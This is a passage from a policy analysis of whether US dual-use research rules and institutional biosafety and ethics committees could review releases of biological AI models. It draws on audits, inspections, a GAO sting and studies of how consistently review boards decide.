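| 2024 | A longer agent list, nine outcomes and potential for misuse, or a PEPP | The local IRE classifies it; the funder decides, after departmental review of PEPP work | Oversight encouraged |
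| 2026 | Any biological agent, one of seven outcomes, and serious consequences for society | The funder, on the ITPRB's recommendation | "Not prohibited" unless an entity of concern is involved |

### What "not prohibited" means for a computational project

The 2026 policy has two sentences on in silico research. The policy applies if a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous biological agent that resulted from computational work. But purely computational research, including developing models and using them to design new biological agents, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern".

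So the drafters had considered software that designs new agents, and chose to apply the policy only when someone proposes to build such an agent. They gave no reason, but one argument for their choice is that a design does no harm until someone builds it. Another is that federal agencies have far more control over laboratories than over software. Both arguments are weaker once the weights are public, because the person who builds the agent may then have no federal funding and no connection to the developers. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures.

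The words "not prohibited" in the clause lift the ban on funding computational work, but they don't remove the duties that come before anyone knows whether the ban applies. People often summarise the clause more broadly, as saying that the policy doesn't apply to computational work. Wain-Hobson reads it roughly that way, as meaning that such work is fine if it stays on the computer.

The policy defines life sciences research broadly, as the study or use of living organisms, viruses or their products, and explicitly includes bioinformatics. A model trained on protein sequences therefore qualifies. Universities with federal life sciences funding must evaluate all such research and attest that "each life sciences research proposal for federal funding" has been through this evaluation. Mondaq's legal summary, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain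 International Projects*, stresses that the duty isn't limited to work that already looks risky.

A computational biology project that seeks federal funding needs an attestation, unless the agencies' guidance exempts it. A privately funded project doesn't need one for a grant application, but the university must still evaluate it. These requirements don't apply to a team that fine-tunes a general language model to answer students' questions, because that isn't life sciences research.

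The protein-design group could truthfully attest that its project is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF, because both require research "with a biological agent". The definition of an agent covers microbes, infectious material and toxins, along with natural or synthetic components of microbes and infectious material that can cause harm. As under the NIH Guidelines, a database sequence or a weight file doesn't qualify on any ordinary reading. The IRE would therefore have no reason to look at the model.

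The policy's references to information don't by themselves bring published model weights under it. Researchers must consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks when they classify a project, and the serious harm to society that the definition requires "could include an information hazard". But an information hazard satisfies only one part of the definition, and the project must also involve a biological agent. The wording is meant for research such as a laboratory study that produces a dangerous virus and then a paper explaining how to make it.

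The policy can apply to a model when the same project includes risky laboratory work. Suppose the group trained its model on data from its own new experiments measuring how thousands of mutations help a live influenza virus escape antibodies. Those experiments might well be potential DGOF research, in which case the IRE would have to write a risk plan with the researcher. The policy allows such a plan to include cybersecurity, limits on the transfer of technology and "information sharing management". An IRE could reasonably use these measures to delay release of the weights or put them under managed access, and the agency could make this a condition of the grant.

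Another group could train a similar model on published data of the same kind, and the policy would place no such condition on that model. The difference depends on where the data came from and has little to do with what the model can do. As more data becomes public, more groups will be able to skip the laboratory stage.

The policy also includes a general instruction for institutions to avoid releasing information that compromises national security or the safety and security of life sciences research. Model weights are information, so a cautious university could cite this instruction when it holds back a model. But the instruction appears among the rules on how universities monitor and report risky projects, and it is too vague to serve as a release rule because it comes with no reviewer, test or deadline.

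The guidance on publication is of little use for model releases. Journals "could consider" giving risky manuscripts a more stringent review, and authors may have to describe their precautions in the cover letter, but uploading weights to a model hub doesn't involve an editor or a cover letter.

For now the government plans to monitor the overlap between biology and AI through a group from several agencies, convened by the White House science office. The office must also review the policy at least every four years. This approach is weaker on paper than the 2024 policy, which at least encouraged local oversight of dangerous models, but the practical loss is small because NIH dropped its plans for that policy almost as soon as they were due to start.

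### Whether a public download involves an entity of concern

The exception for entities of concern comes from a separate ban on funding research with certain foreign partners and is unrelated to how dangerous a model is. Under the policy, research involves an entity of concern if it takes place in a country of concern, or if a person or institution of concern carries it out elsewhere outside the United States.

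The more natural reading is that an open-weight release doesn't involve an entity of concern, even though people in every listed country will be able to use the model. A stranger in one of those countries who downloads the weights is not carrying out the developers' research. Funding agencies check the names and affiliations of a project's key personnel, who must contribute to it in a "substantive, measurable way", and a downloader contributes nothing. Any later work the downloader does with the model is a separate project, almost certainly without US funding.

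If the ban covered public downloads, any computational biologist with a federal grant who published a tool online would be breaking the policy. It would be strange to ban so much in a clause that begins by permitting computational work, even if the ban exists to keep American research from helping hostile governments and a public download helps them as much as a joint project would. The U.S. Government also says in the same policy that it values sharing the results of life sciences research.

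Collaboration is riskier for developers than publication. If a co-author at a university in a country of concern trains part of the model, the project involves an entity of concern and can't receive federal money, however harmless the model is. An all-American team could use a federal grant to build a far more capable model. Open-source projects fall in between, since a volunteer abroad who fixes a typo in the code is surely not key personnel, but one who writes the training software might be.

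Managed access could create more legal doubt than open release. A group that approves a user in a listed country, answers that user's questions and adapts the model in response is getting close to joint research, unlike a group that only uploads the weights. The agencies could remove this perverse incentive to release openly by adding a sentence to their guidance.

Much depends on the list of entities of concern, which the government still has to publish. Officials had 120 days to name the entities, and Wain-Hobson noted that the July text included no list of countries. According to NIH, the countries of concern under the 2024 policy were China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela, but the new list may differ. US export controls still apply separately, so a release that the dual-use policy permits may still be unlawful.

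### Lists and outcomes as triggers for reviewing AI models

From 2012 to 2024, policies on dual-use research of concern (DURC) used a list of agents to decide which projects a committee should examine, then used outcomes to decide which of those projects were of concern. The 2026 policy uses only outcomes. This difference matters for AI because most proposals to regulate models start with something like a list, such as all models above a certain size.

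A list is easy to apply. Researchers know whether their lab has plague bacteria, and two universities will give the same answer. In a department with 200 projects, staff using a list might identify three for committee review within an afternoon. Under an outcome test, somebody has to assess all 200. That is mostly done by the researchers themselves, who have a conflict of interest because they want their grants.

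But lists go out of date and miss anything new. The list of 15 stood for 12 years. An outcome test can cover an engineered microbe that nobody has named yet, which is presumably why the drafters switched to one in 2026. Wain-Hobson praises case-by-case review of grey areas for the same reason, arguing that no number of lists could cover everything research might produce.

The reaction so far suggests that outcomes are hard to apply as criteria even to pathogens. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news item from an association of environmental journalists, reports that scientists, even some who favour tighter regulation, worry that the vague wording could make the rules less clear. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper, recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria for deciding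 what counts as DGOF, which suggests that the definition isn't yet clear enough to apply consistently.

The difficulty is greater with AI models. A reviewer can ask scientists what they expect to happen in an experiment, but a protein-design model can be used for many purposes. Its developers may want better enzymes, while one user among thousands wants a toxin. The 2026 test is whether the research has a substantial risk of achieving a harmful outcome, but a model achieves nothing until someone uses it. A version for AI would have to assess how much the model adds to what a user could already do. A committee would need results from testing the model to judge that, whereas an IRE can often review an experiment from a written description.

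A list of named AI models would be out of date within months, and a size threshold would miss the small specialised models that universities tend to build. A list based on training data looks more promising for biological models. Developers know whether they trained on viruses that infect humans or on the sequences of known toxins, and they can report it on a form without testing the model. But a model trained without these data may still learn something useful about viruses from related data, and a user can later add the omitted sequences through fine-tuning.

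The older two-step design probably suits universities better than the 2026 one. Universities could clear most models quickly by checking them against a short list of data types and model functions, and a committee would examine the capabilities of the rest. Someone would have to update the list far more often than every 12 years. Researchers should also be able to refer a model that doesn't match the list, because its developers may be the first to notice a capability that the people who wrote the list hadn't imagined.

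## What audits, inspections and accidents show about the committees

A university that used an existing committee to review model releases would also take on that committee's habits, which can't be learned from the written rules. Campaigners and reporters have checked these habits by requesting minutes and accident reports, federal inspectors by visiting laboratories, and government auditors by studying the agencies in charge and, once, by submitting a fake study. These checks can find missing paperwork and hidden failures, but they can't count the harms a committee prevented, because accidents that didn't happen aren't recorded.

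### Committees without minutes

In January 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, faxed nearly 400 universities, companies and laboratories to ask for the minutes of their last two IBC meetings. The NIH Guidelines tell institutions to give these minutes to anyone who asks. *Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny* (Field, 2005), in the Chronicle of Higher Education, reported that about four in five universities replied, but only two-thirds of the public universities and 57% of the private ones produced minutes that showed a committee reviewing research. Fewer than half of the biotechnology companies replied at all.

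Some institutions' explanations were worse than the gaps they were meant to explain. The Medical College of Wisconsin said its committee had reviewed 222 projects in three and a half years, but it could produce only approval letters. A biosafety officer at the University of Hawaii supplied minutes of two meetings and later admitted writing them from memory for the Sunshine Project. The group's director took further cases to Congress. *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* (Hammond, 2007) describes how Utah State University's committee met for the first time after his request arrived. Its leaders then gave the members a list of projects they had supposedly approved over the previous six and a half years.

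A request for minutes tests whether a committee keeps and shares records, but not whether anyone competent reviewed the experiments. Rockefeller University had one set of minutes for 161 projects because its committee worked by e-mail, but the members may have read every proposal carefully. Tidy records are also weak evidence of proper review. AlphaVax, a vaccine company, had a memo on file stating that its committee met and approved a project change on 12 July 2006, but according to Hammond, the company conceded that the committee hadn't met since May 2003.

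In 2006 the Sunshine Project used a stronger method. It asked every registered committee for three years of minutes, then checked the minutes from 100 institutions with laboratories at biosafety level 3 (the second-highest level of containment) or above against public databases of federal grants. The minutes of only two institutions showed that the committee had reviewed every grant that seemed to need such a laboratory. Thirty-two of the 100 institutions had no matching grants, so the fair figure is two out of 68. In addition, 73% of the committees didn't routinely name the organisms in their minutes, so many reviews could have taken place that an outsider couldn't match to a grant.

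The 2004 survey is especially relevant to AI models because the government was about to give the committees a new task, looking for dual-use research, much as a university might now give them model releases. Several scientists told Field that the committees weren't fit for it. Ronald Atlas, who had sat on the expert panel that proposed the idea, conceded that some committees had been lax but thought the system could be repaired. NIH blamed misunderstandings of broadly worded guidelines and responded mainly with advice, such as a memo to all committees, *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (Patterson, 2004). In about 30 years, NIH had cut off funding only once, when a professor took a gene therapy study abroad to avoid review.

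One complaint concerned the Institute for Genomic Research, later part of the Venter Institute, which mostly read and analysed genomes, much as a modern computational biology department does. After Hammond complained, the institute admitted that its committee had never met before 2002 and that nine projects had missed review, some of them involving genetic material from plague and other dangerous bacteria. It also said that another 116 genetic engineering projects didn't need review. NIH checked that the committee had since reviewed the nine and closed the case. Hammond found no sign in the correspondence that NIH had checked the other 116.

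A committee for model weights could easily be in the same position. It would rely on developers to decide whether their models fell within its remit, and its records would not show whether they had decided correctly. The 2026 dual-use policy at least provides for audits of attestations that research is outside its scope.

### Texas A&M and the limits of self-reporting

In 2006 a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after experiments with a chamber that sprays bacteria into the air. Other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever. *Brucella* and the Q fever bacterium are both select agents. Federal rules gave laboratories seven days to report such incidents, according to Campus Safety's *Texas A&M under Investigation for Missing Disease Reports*. The university reported the brucellosis case to the Centers for Disease Control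 and Prevention (CDC) in April 2007, a year after doctors had confirmed it, according to CIDRAP's *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*.

The Sunshine Project made the incidents public through requests under Texas's public records law. The university first replied with a single page, then produced about 3,000 after several months of argument and the involvement of a district attorney. The CDC had missed the case during a routine inspection in 2006, after the worker fell ill. When its inspectors returned in 2007 knowing what to look for, they found more unreported exposures and learned that people without federal permission, including the sick worker, had handled dangerous agents. Hammond partly blames the university's lack of candour for the earlier miss.

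A university official said that the health policy at the time didn't require staff to report mere exposure to Q fever, but nobody explained the delay over the brucellosis case.

The CDC suspended the university's work with select agents, and in February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million. The HHS inspector general called this the largest fine it had imposed for such violations, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *A&M to Pay $1 Million for Safety Failures at Biodefense Labs* (2008). Most earlier fines had been between $12,000 and $50,000, and The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus* reports that the university had first proposed $10,000. By the time it offered $1 million, its laboratories had been idle for seven months and it wanted to reopen them. The suspension seems to have hurt the university more than the fine. Both penalties came from the law on select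 agents, which has its own inspectors, not from the NIH Guidelines.

Other universities then began to report more. The University of Texas at San Antonio and a University of Texas health centre in Houston each produced an accident report dated after the Texas A&M story broke, and each said it had no earlier records of any incident. Accidents probably happened before that spring but went unrecorded. Readers therefore can't tell from a low published count whether a laboratory is safe or just doesn't record its incidents.

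Hammond also listed accidents from committee minutes. At the University of North Carolina, a fan failed while the alarm was switched off, exposing workers to tuberculosis. The US Army had inspected and approved the laboratory a month earlier. At the University of Wisconsin, the committee approved work on complete genetic copies of the Ebola virus at a lower containment level than the NIH Guidelines require, and NIH, which was funding the work, didn't notice. The Wisconsin case is more worrying for anyone designing a new committee, because the committee reviewed the project and still approved too low a containment level.

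The committees' defenders can fairly say that serious accidents are rare. None of the incidents on Hammond's list involved an infection outside a laboratory. Hammond notes that the list over-represents relatively open institutions, so a university could look bad just because it kept honest records.

Sometimes a researcher never asks the committee for approval. Another Wisconsin laboratory made antibiotic-resistant strains of *Brucella* without approval from the university or the government. A routine CDC inspection revealed the strains in August 2007, according to AVMA's *Wisconsin professor suspended for unauthorized research* (2010). The university closed the laboratory, and the bacteria were destroyed.

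An unapproved model release would be easier to spot than an unapproved strain in a freezer, because the weights would be on a public website under the developers' names. A university could search the main model hubs every week, but it couldn't destroy downloaded copies or tell from the weights what data the group had used in training. Reports of harm would be even scarcer than in biosafety, because a sick laboratory worker is at least on campus, while someone who misuses a downloaded model has no reason to tell the developers.

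### Secrecy and the 2025 rule on minutes

Eighteen years after Hammond's faxes, Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) repeated the exercise on a small scale, asking eight institutions in the New York area for minutes and permission to attend a meeting. After six weeks, none had supplied minutes. Four eventually did, and a fifth had them ready after nearly five months. Eight institutions in one area can't represent the country, and a few universities elsewhere answered faster, but institutions were supposed to release minutes on request under the guidelines throughout this period.

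The reporter also watched three meetings, which are better evidence of how members think than minutes are. The discussions were brisk and substantial. At Columbia University, a community member with experience of clinical research asked whether a laboratory that wanted to study both the SARS and MERS viruses had adequate measures to keep them apart. The members knew a journalist was present, so they may have been more careful than usual, but the question required an understanding of the project.

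NIH told Undark that it doesn't audit the committees, because auditing isn't its role as a funder. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers and a longtime critic, argued that a university that judges its own research has a built-in conflict of interest. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant, replied that universities have good reasons to avoid trouble and that weak programmes are rare in her experience. She may well be right about institutions that hire biosafety consultants, but they may not be representative.

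There is also evidence that pressure from NIH can improve a committee. In 2007, NIH found that Virginia Tech's committee wasn't functioning properly and made it review all the relevant research on campus again. Zach Adelman, who later chaired the committee, described applications of 50 to 100 pages and tense conversations with senior professors whose work fell short, while he needed senior colleagues to approve his tenure. A young computer scientist who had to tell a famous colleague to delay a model's release would face the same difficulty. Adelman came away convinced that a committee can be effective if it has a committed chair and strong support from the university.

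In March 2025 NIH announced that, instead of relying on requests, it would publish the membership of every active committee, and that institutions should post the minutes of all meetings held from 1 June 2025 as soon as the committee has approved them and removed anything it may withhold. The notice doesn't define what an institution may withhold. Minutes from the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's committee (2025) record the view that it could black out project titles only to protect trade secrets, patents, or campus or national security. At Virginia Tech, university lawyers review the minutes before they go online.

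Committees sometimes have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Biosafety officers told Undark that some researchers fear harassment, and that the location of certain laboratories is sensitive. Minutes about AI models would raise a harder problem, because a frank explanation of why a model is dangerous could help people cause harm. A committee could avoid much of this risk by publishing the model's name, the decision and any conditions, and keeping the technical reasons confidential.

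Published minutes would also come too late to stop a bad release. A committee normally approves its minutes at the next meeting, perhaps a month later, by which time an open-weight model could already have thousands of users.

### Three federal reviews in five years

The 2017 framework for pandemic pathogens had a different weakness, which was that hardly any proposals reached the reviewers. A 2020 coronavirus relief law directed the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to examine how HHS oversaw this research. By the time GAO reported in January 2023, HHS had reviewed three proposals in about five years, all referred by NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. HHS's recommendations on them weren't binding.

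Three referrals could be the right number, since few scientists propose to make a pandemic virus more dangerous, but GAO objected that nobody could tell. Referral depended on whether the work was "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen, and HHS hadn't defined the phrase. Becker's Hospital Review quotes GAO's conclusion that the wording allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations" and left the department unsure whether it was seeing every proposal it should. An audit of this kind can show that the standard for referral is unclear. To find out which proposals agencies should have referred but didn't, someone would have to review a sample of the ones they didn't refer.

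GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) also criticised the policy as unclear about how HHS reviewed and approved proposals. Scientists had been submitting proposals without knowing whether anyone on the panel understood their field. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, GAO's proposed remedies include a written standard for "reasonably anticipated" and publication of non-sensitive facts about the review, such as who takes part and what expertise they have.

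The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government, was asked to assess how effective the same framework was. It relied on expert deliberation, with two working groups and a public meeting on 27 January 2023, so its findings are informed judgements about the policy, not measurements of what agencies did. In its draft report, the board argued that the definition was too narrow because it focused on pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent (NSABB 2023). According to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*, the board also wanted to include moderately transmissible pathogens.

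Universities worried about who would have to do the extra work. EBRC (2023), a consortium of engineering biology researchers, warned the government that institutions might close down lines of research they had no capacity to review, or set the threshold for review so high that they missed chances to add safeguards. It also said that local review can be quicker than federal review and might make scientists think about misuse when they design a project. The warning is a reasonable defence of committees that receive new duties without new money. It also suggests that a university with no expert in AI evaluation might respond to a vague rule on AI models by sending almost nothing to its committee, or by discouraging work on models altogether.

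A model committee that saw three cases in five years would also lack practice. Its members would barely remember the previous case when the next one arrived, and the models would have changed a lot in between.

### A fake study and a choice of boards

Audits of real files can't easily show whether a committee would catch a bad application, because nobody knows in advance which applications are bad. GAO avoided this problem when it tested ethics boards by inventing a bad application. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress that his investigators made up a medical device company with only a mailbox, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. They designed the device to resemble devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classes as posing a significant risk, and sent the study plan to three commercial IRBs.

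One board approved the study seven votes to none, after asking for minor changes such as a consent form that a ten-year-old could read. Its minutes called the device "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had cleared the device for sale, and the board didn't check this in the FDA's public database. The other boards asked for so much evidence, including the results of the fictitious animal tests, that the investigators gave up. A member of one of these boards later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

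The test shows that such a failure was possible, but not how common it was. GAO approached only three boards and deliberately chose ones with light initial paperwork. All were independent companies, while most IRBs belong to universities. The investigators also lied throughout, which few academic researchers do. Even so, none of the boards, including the two that did everything else well, questioned the forged licence or the invented CV.

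A committee reviewing a model would be just as exposed to false or careless claims. Developers might say that they had left virus sequences out of the training data, or that their tests had found no dangerous capability. The committee would have to check some of these claims itself, by inspecting the data or rerunning the tests. Otherwise, it would be doing what the first board did when it accepted the FDA clearance.

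GAO also set up its own ethics board, with no medical expertise, and advertised it with the slogan "Fast Approval!". Five companies enquired, and a sixth sent in the documents for a real trial involving invasive surgery. HHS registered the fake board and accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company, which allowed the company to apply for federal research money. HHS officials said that three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 applications every month. They said closer checks wouldn't be worthwhile even with more staff, because the funding process would probably expose a fraud. But one of the boards that rejected the study had found the company more credible because HHS had given the company a number.

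Coast IRB, the board that approved the study, said it had trusted its members' professional credentials too much and promised reforms. Within weeks, Coast announced its closure, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. More than 70 registrations with HHS had named Coast as a reviewer, so many real studies had relied on it.

This arrangement is risky because a board that earns fees has some reason to be quick and agreeable, and an applicant who expects trouble from one board can go to another. Biosafety review has moved the same way. In 2022 three companies ran more than 1,000 IBCs, according to Undark. One charged about $6,000 a year, and another, Advarra, aimed to review proposals within six working days. Advarra's head of biosafety denied that this weakens review, arguing that pay doesn't depend on the decision and that a reputation for rubber-stamping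 would ruin the business. Coast's fate gives his argument some support, although it took an undercover investigation to expose the board.

Some institutions leave the system when pressed to disclose their records. In November 2006 the Sunshine Project complained to NIH about 40 private committees that had refused to release minutes. Seventeen of the organisations responded by cancelling their committee's registration, and only eight released any minutes. A university that depends on NIH money can't withdraw so easily. But if each institution had its own committee for AI models, co-authors could submit a model to the most lenient one, unless the rules named the responsible committee in advance and required applicants to disclose earlier refusals.

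### No measure of success

In a broader follow-up study, *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), GAO found that HHS oversees about 2,300 ethics boards in the United States but inspects few of them. One HHS agency aims for three or four routine inspections a year. At four a year, it would need 575 years to visit every board once, though the FDA also inspects boards and both agencies can investigate specific complaints. HHS hadn't worked out how many inspections it needed.

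*The Problem*, a page by University of Pennsylvania researchers who study whether the boards work, points out the report's more basic finding, that the agencies hadn't assessed this. The US had by then required ethics review for decades. GAO recommended that HHS bring experts together to "examine approaches for measuring IRB effectiveness" (quoted by PRIM&R, a professional body for research ethics, 2023). The department's advisory committee spent much of a meeting that March discussing how to do this.

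This is partly excusable, because the obvious measures of a board's performance are poor. A board that rejects nothing may be careless, or its researchers may have learned to submit good plans. Speed is easy to measure, but measuring it can reward hasty reviews, and GAO noted in 1996 that some boards spent only a minute or two on each one. Inspectors can check that enough members attended and that somebody kept minutes, but a board can meet both requirements and still approve a dangerous study, as Coast did.

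There would be even less evidence for judging committees that review models. An ethics board can at least learn how many participants were injured in the studies it approved. A committee that refused to release a protein-design model would never learn what people would have done with it, and one that approved a model might not hear of misuse for years, if ever. A committee's skill at spotting problems is easier to measure. With the committee's agreement, a university could copy GAO's method by occasionally slipping in a test application with a known fault, such as a false statement about the training data, and recording how often the members notice.

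## What studies show about committees' consistency and expertise

Sending the same application to several committees can test whether they are consistent. Medical researchers have often done this unintentionally, because a study at ten hospitals used to need approval from each hospital's institutional review board (IRB). The plan was the same everywhere, so any difference in the answers came from the boards or from local conditions.

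### One study, many boards

Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, followed one observational study, which tested no treatment, through ethics review at 43 primary care clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers had designed the study to qualify for expedited review by a single experienced board member, but only ten sites handled it that way. Thirty-one sent it to the full board, one exempted it from review although it didn't qualify for exemption, and one rejected it as too risky.

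Approval took 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286. Staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process over 19 months, or nearly 110 hours per clinic. About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, but only 12% wanted a change to the study's substance or procedures. Most of the other requests concerned the wording of the consent form. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. All 43 clinics belonged to one health system, so independent universities might well disagree more.

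Smaller studies found similar differences. *Variation in local institutional review board evaluations* describes a patient safety project in which researchers spent two days at each of five hospitals, watching heart operations and interviewing staff. One board exempted the project from review, while another reviewed it in full committee and required verbal consent from patients and operating room staff. Approval took from six weeks to six months.

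An expedited review isn't always quicker than a full one. The trade-press article *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* describes a survey in which Elaine Larson's group at Columbia University examined how boards had handled one study. Most boards expedited it, and 17% required a full review. The expedited reviews took a median of 30 days and the full reviews 25, perhaps because a full board has a fixed meeting date and a single reviewer doesn't. A university that offered a fast track for harmless AI models would need to give the reviewer a deadline.

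Some of the cost comes from having many boards, however careful each one is. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research* describes a VA research programme that sent more than 100 applications, amendments and renewals to 13 boards over six years, for four related projects on depression care. *The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* describes a study that nine boards reviewed. The boards wouldn't communicate with each other, and the sites often didn't let the coordinating team contact board staff directly, so the team spent long periods relaying messages. The process produced over 15,000 pages of material, but the study's essential procedures never changed substantially.

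The nine-board study concluded that review had no discernible effect on the protection of participants. It also noted that no participant came to harm, but in a low-risk observational study that would probably have been true without any review. Most of this evidence is limited because it comes from researchers who were waiting for approval themselves and concerns low-risk studies, where a board's demands are easiest to resent. Boards may agree more about a dangerous drug trial. Some differences between boards are also legitimate, since state laws vary and a local board may know something about its patients that the researchers don't. But local conditions seem unlikely to explain why one VA site exempted an observational study and another rejected it as too risky.

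Much of the disagreement was about how much review a study needed, which is harder to settle when the rules don't cover that kind of study. Chodos and Lee (2015), in *Journalists, district attorneys and researchers*, discuss research on hospitals and clinics as institutions. This research has no individual human subjects, and federal regulations don't specify what review it needs, if any. Boards may therefore treat similar studies differently, even though a study can hurt a hospital or its employees if identifying information becomes public. AI models are in much the same position, because existing rules don't cover them and a release can still harm people. Universities that told their committees to review "risky" models without defining the term should expect the committees' decisions to vary in the same way.

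Inconsistency would also do more damage with models. A hospital board that wrongly approves a study puts that hospital's patients at risk, but if a university committee wrongly approves an open-weight release, everyone can download the weights. Suppose five universities build a dangerous model together, and each of their committees independently has a one in five chance of missing the danger. If the developers need only one committee's approval and can try all five, their chance of getting it is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

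If all five committees must approve a model, the chance that a dangerous one gets through falls to 0.03%, but harmless models are blocked more often. If each committee wrongly refuses a harmless model one time in ten, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five will block it. These figures assume that the committees make mistakes independently. In practice they would often miss the same thing, so the chance of all five approving a dangerous model would be higher than 0.03%.

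### What boards discuss

Boards could agree with each other and still spend their time on the wrong things. Lidz and colleagues (2012) studied 104 reviews by 20 boards at 10 large medical institutions. According to the summary in *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, the boards consistently discussed the consent form and asked for changes to it in 88% of cases. In half of the reviews, they didn't compare the study's risks with its benefits, although the regulations require this comparison for approval. In 21% of reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, they didn't address ways of reducing that risk.

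The boards also often asked for changes to the design of the research. *Reimagining Human Research Protections* treats such requests as normally outside the boards' job. That seems too strict, because the Common Rule requires boards to check that a study uses procedures consistent with sound research design and doesn't expose people to unnecessary risk. Boards therefore need members who can judge a design.

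Committee members may have considered a problem even if nobody raised it in the meeting. They usually read the plan beforehand, and *Institutional Review Board Assessment* notes that a lack of discussion may simply mean that a proposal is straightforward. Even so, the emphasis on consent forms is easy to understand, because any careful reader can improve a form, while weighing a study's risks takes knowledge of the field. A committee reviewing AI models without the right experts would probably do the same, spending most of its meeting on the licence and the model's written description and very little on what the model can do.

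Adding one expert might not fix this. The same article on board assessment says that a few members often dominate discussions because of their authority, expertise or personality, so an attendance list can't show whether the required perspectives had any influence. It recommends matching the members at a meeting to the studies on the agenda, and regularly asking members whether they feel heard. If only one committee member understood machine learning, the others couldn't tell whether that person was wrong.

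Researchers know much more about how ethics review boards differ than about whether they protect research participants. Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 studies of US boards in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* and found considerable variation but little evidence on effectiveness. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* covered 198 papers on ethics review. Of these, 74% assessed administrative processes and 52% reported board members' views, but only seven studied research participants.

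### One board for each study

The US government's main response to inconsistent reviews was to use fewer boards. *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials* (2002) argued for this in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It cited federal inspectors who had found that boards had to "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise", and it linked the strain to minimal, often perfunctory review of research already under way. NIH's National Cancer Institute set up a central board for large cancer trials around this time.

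Since January 2018, NIH has required a single IRB for most studies it funds that follow the same protocol at several US sites. Since January 2020, the Common Rule has required one for most federally supported research involving more than one US institution. Exceptions apply if another law, including tribal law, requires more than one review, or if the funding agency decides that a single board isn't appropriate for a study. The participating institutions sign agreements to rely on the chosen board. They remain responsible for conducting the study properly at their own sites, and they usually tell the board about relevant local laws and conditions.

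The evidence on central review is mostly about speed. Wagner and colleagues (2010), in *Costs and Benefits of the National Cancer Institute Central Institutional Review Board*, surveyed staff at institutions that used the central board and at others that used their own. Reviews took about a month less with the central board. But the institutions using it had chosen to join, so they may already have been better organised, and the comparison predates the federal requirements. The study also didn't test whether the central board made better decisions. Because a single board makes one decision per study, decisions can't differ between sites, but any mistake affects all of them.

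A single-committee rule would suit AI models better than it suits clinical trials. A trial takes place in particular hospitals with particular patients, whereas a published model is the same file wherever someone downloads it, so five universities have little reason to review it separately. The rule would also stop developers from trying one committee after another, if they couldn't choose the committee themselves. Under the Common Rule, the funding agency names the review board or accepts the one the lead institution proposes. A privately funded model would have no funding agency to do this, so the universities would have to agree in advance on who chooses the committee.

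### How biosafety staff judged the 2024 policy

The most useful recent evidence on biosafety is about the people who would have had to apply the 2024 dual-use policy. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, report on a workshop in Reno, Nevada, in October 2024, seven months before the policy was due to take effect. The 45 participants included biosafety officers, biosafety committee chairs, compliance staff and some laboratory heads, from universities, medical research institutes and federal laboratories. The organisers invited them through professional networks and associations, choosing people from different kinds and sizes of institution.

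Over two days the participants held two plenary discussions and 16 small-group sessions. The organisers promised them anonymity so that they could speak frankly. The researchers recorded the sessions and produced more than 200,000 words of transcript. They read the transcripts for recurring themes, developed a set of codes from them, and applied the codes to the whole text. This is a good way to find out what worries people, but it can't show how widespread a worry is among biosafety staff in general. The participants were also judging a policy they had read but not yet used.

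Most of them supported its aims but thought the text too vague to apply. One asked how to define "directly" and "reasonably", two words on which the definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC) depended. Another feared that two institutions would read the rules in opposite ways, as the IRB studies would suggest. A third pointed out that scientists change the host range of ordinary microbes "all the time" and worried about having to review every *E. coli* experiment on campus. That fear was probably exaggerated, because the policy's mandatory list of agents left out common laboratory strains. But if a specialist who had read the text couldn't be sure of this, a busy researcher was unlikely to be sure either.

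Participants also didn't know what a risk mitigation plan should contain, such as whether to stop the work, use a different organism or restrict what the group published. Nobody could say who would judge whether a plan was good enough. They asked for real cases that explained the specific concern, and for a telephone number to call with questions. One suggested rating confidence as high, medium or low, as intelligence analysts do. Reviewers of AI models could easily do the same. A reviewer who had to write "low confidence that this model helps design toxins" would at least reveal how little evidence there was.

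Participants' complaints about staff and training followed from the policy's vagueness. "I'll train anyone on anything. I just need to know what to train," one said. Another, whose institution had about 200 approved projects, didn't know whether they would all need a second review. At one university, preparations had stopped while the research office waited for guidance from the funding agencies. Participants objected that the government had expanded the requirements without adding money. Some doubted that the extra paperwork would make anyone safer, and one predicted that scientists would become "wordsmiths", describing their projects so that the policy wouldn't cover them.

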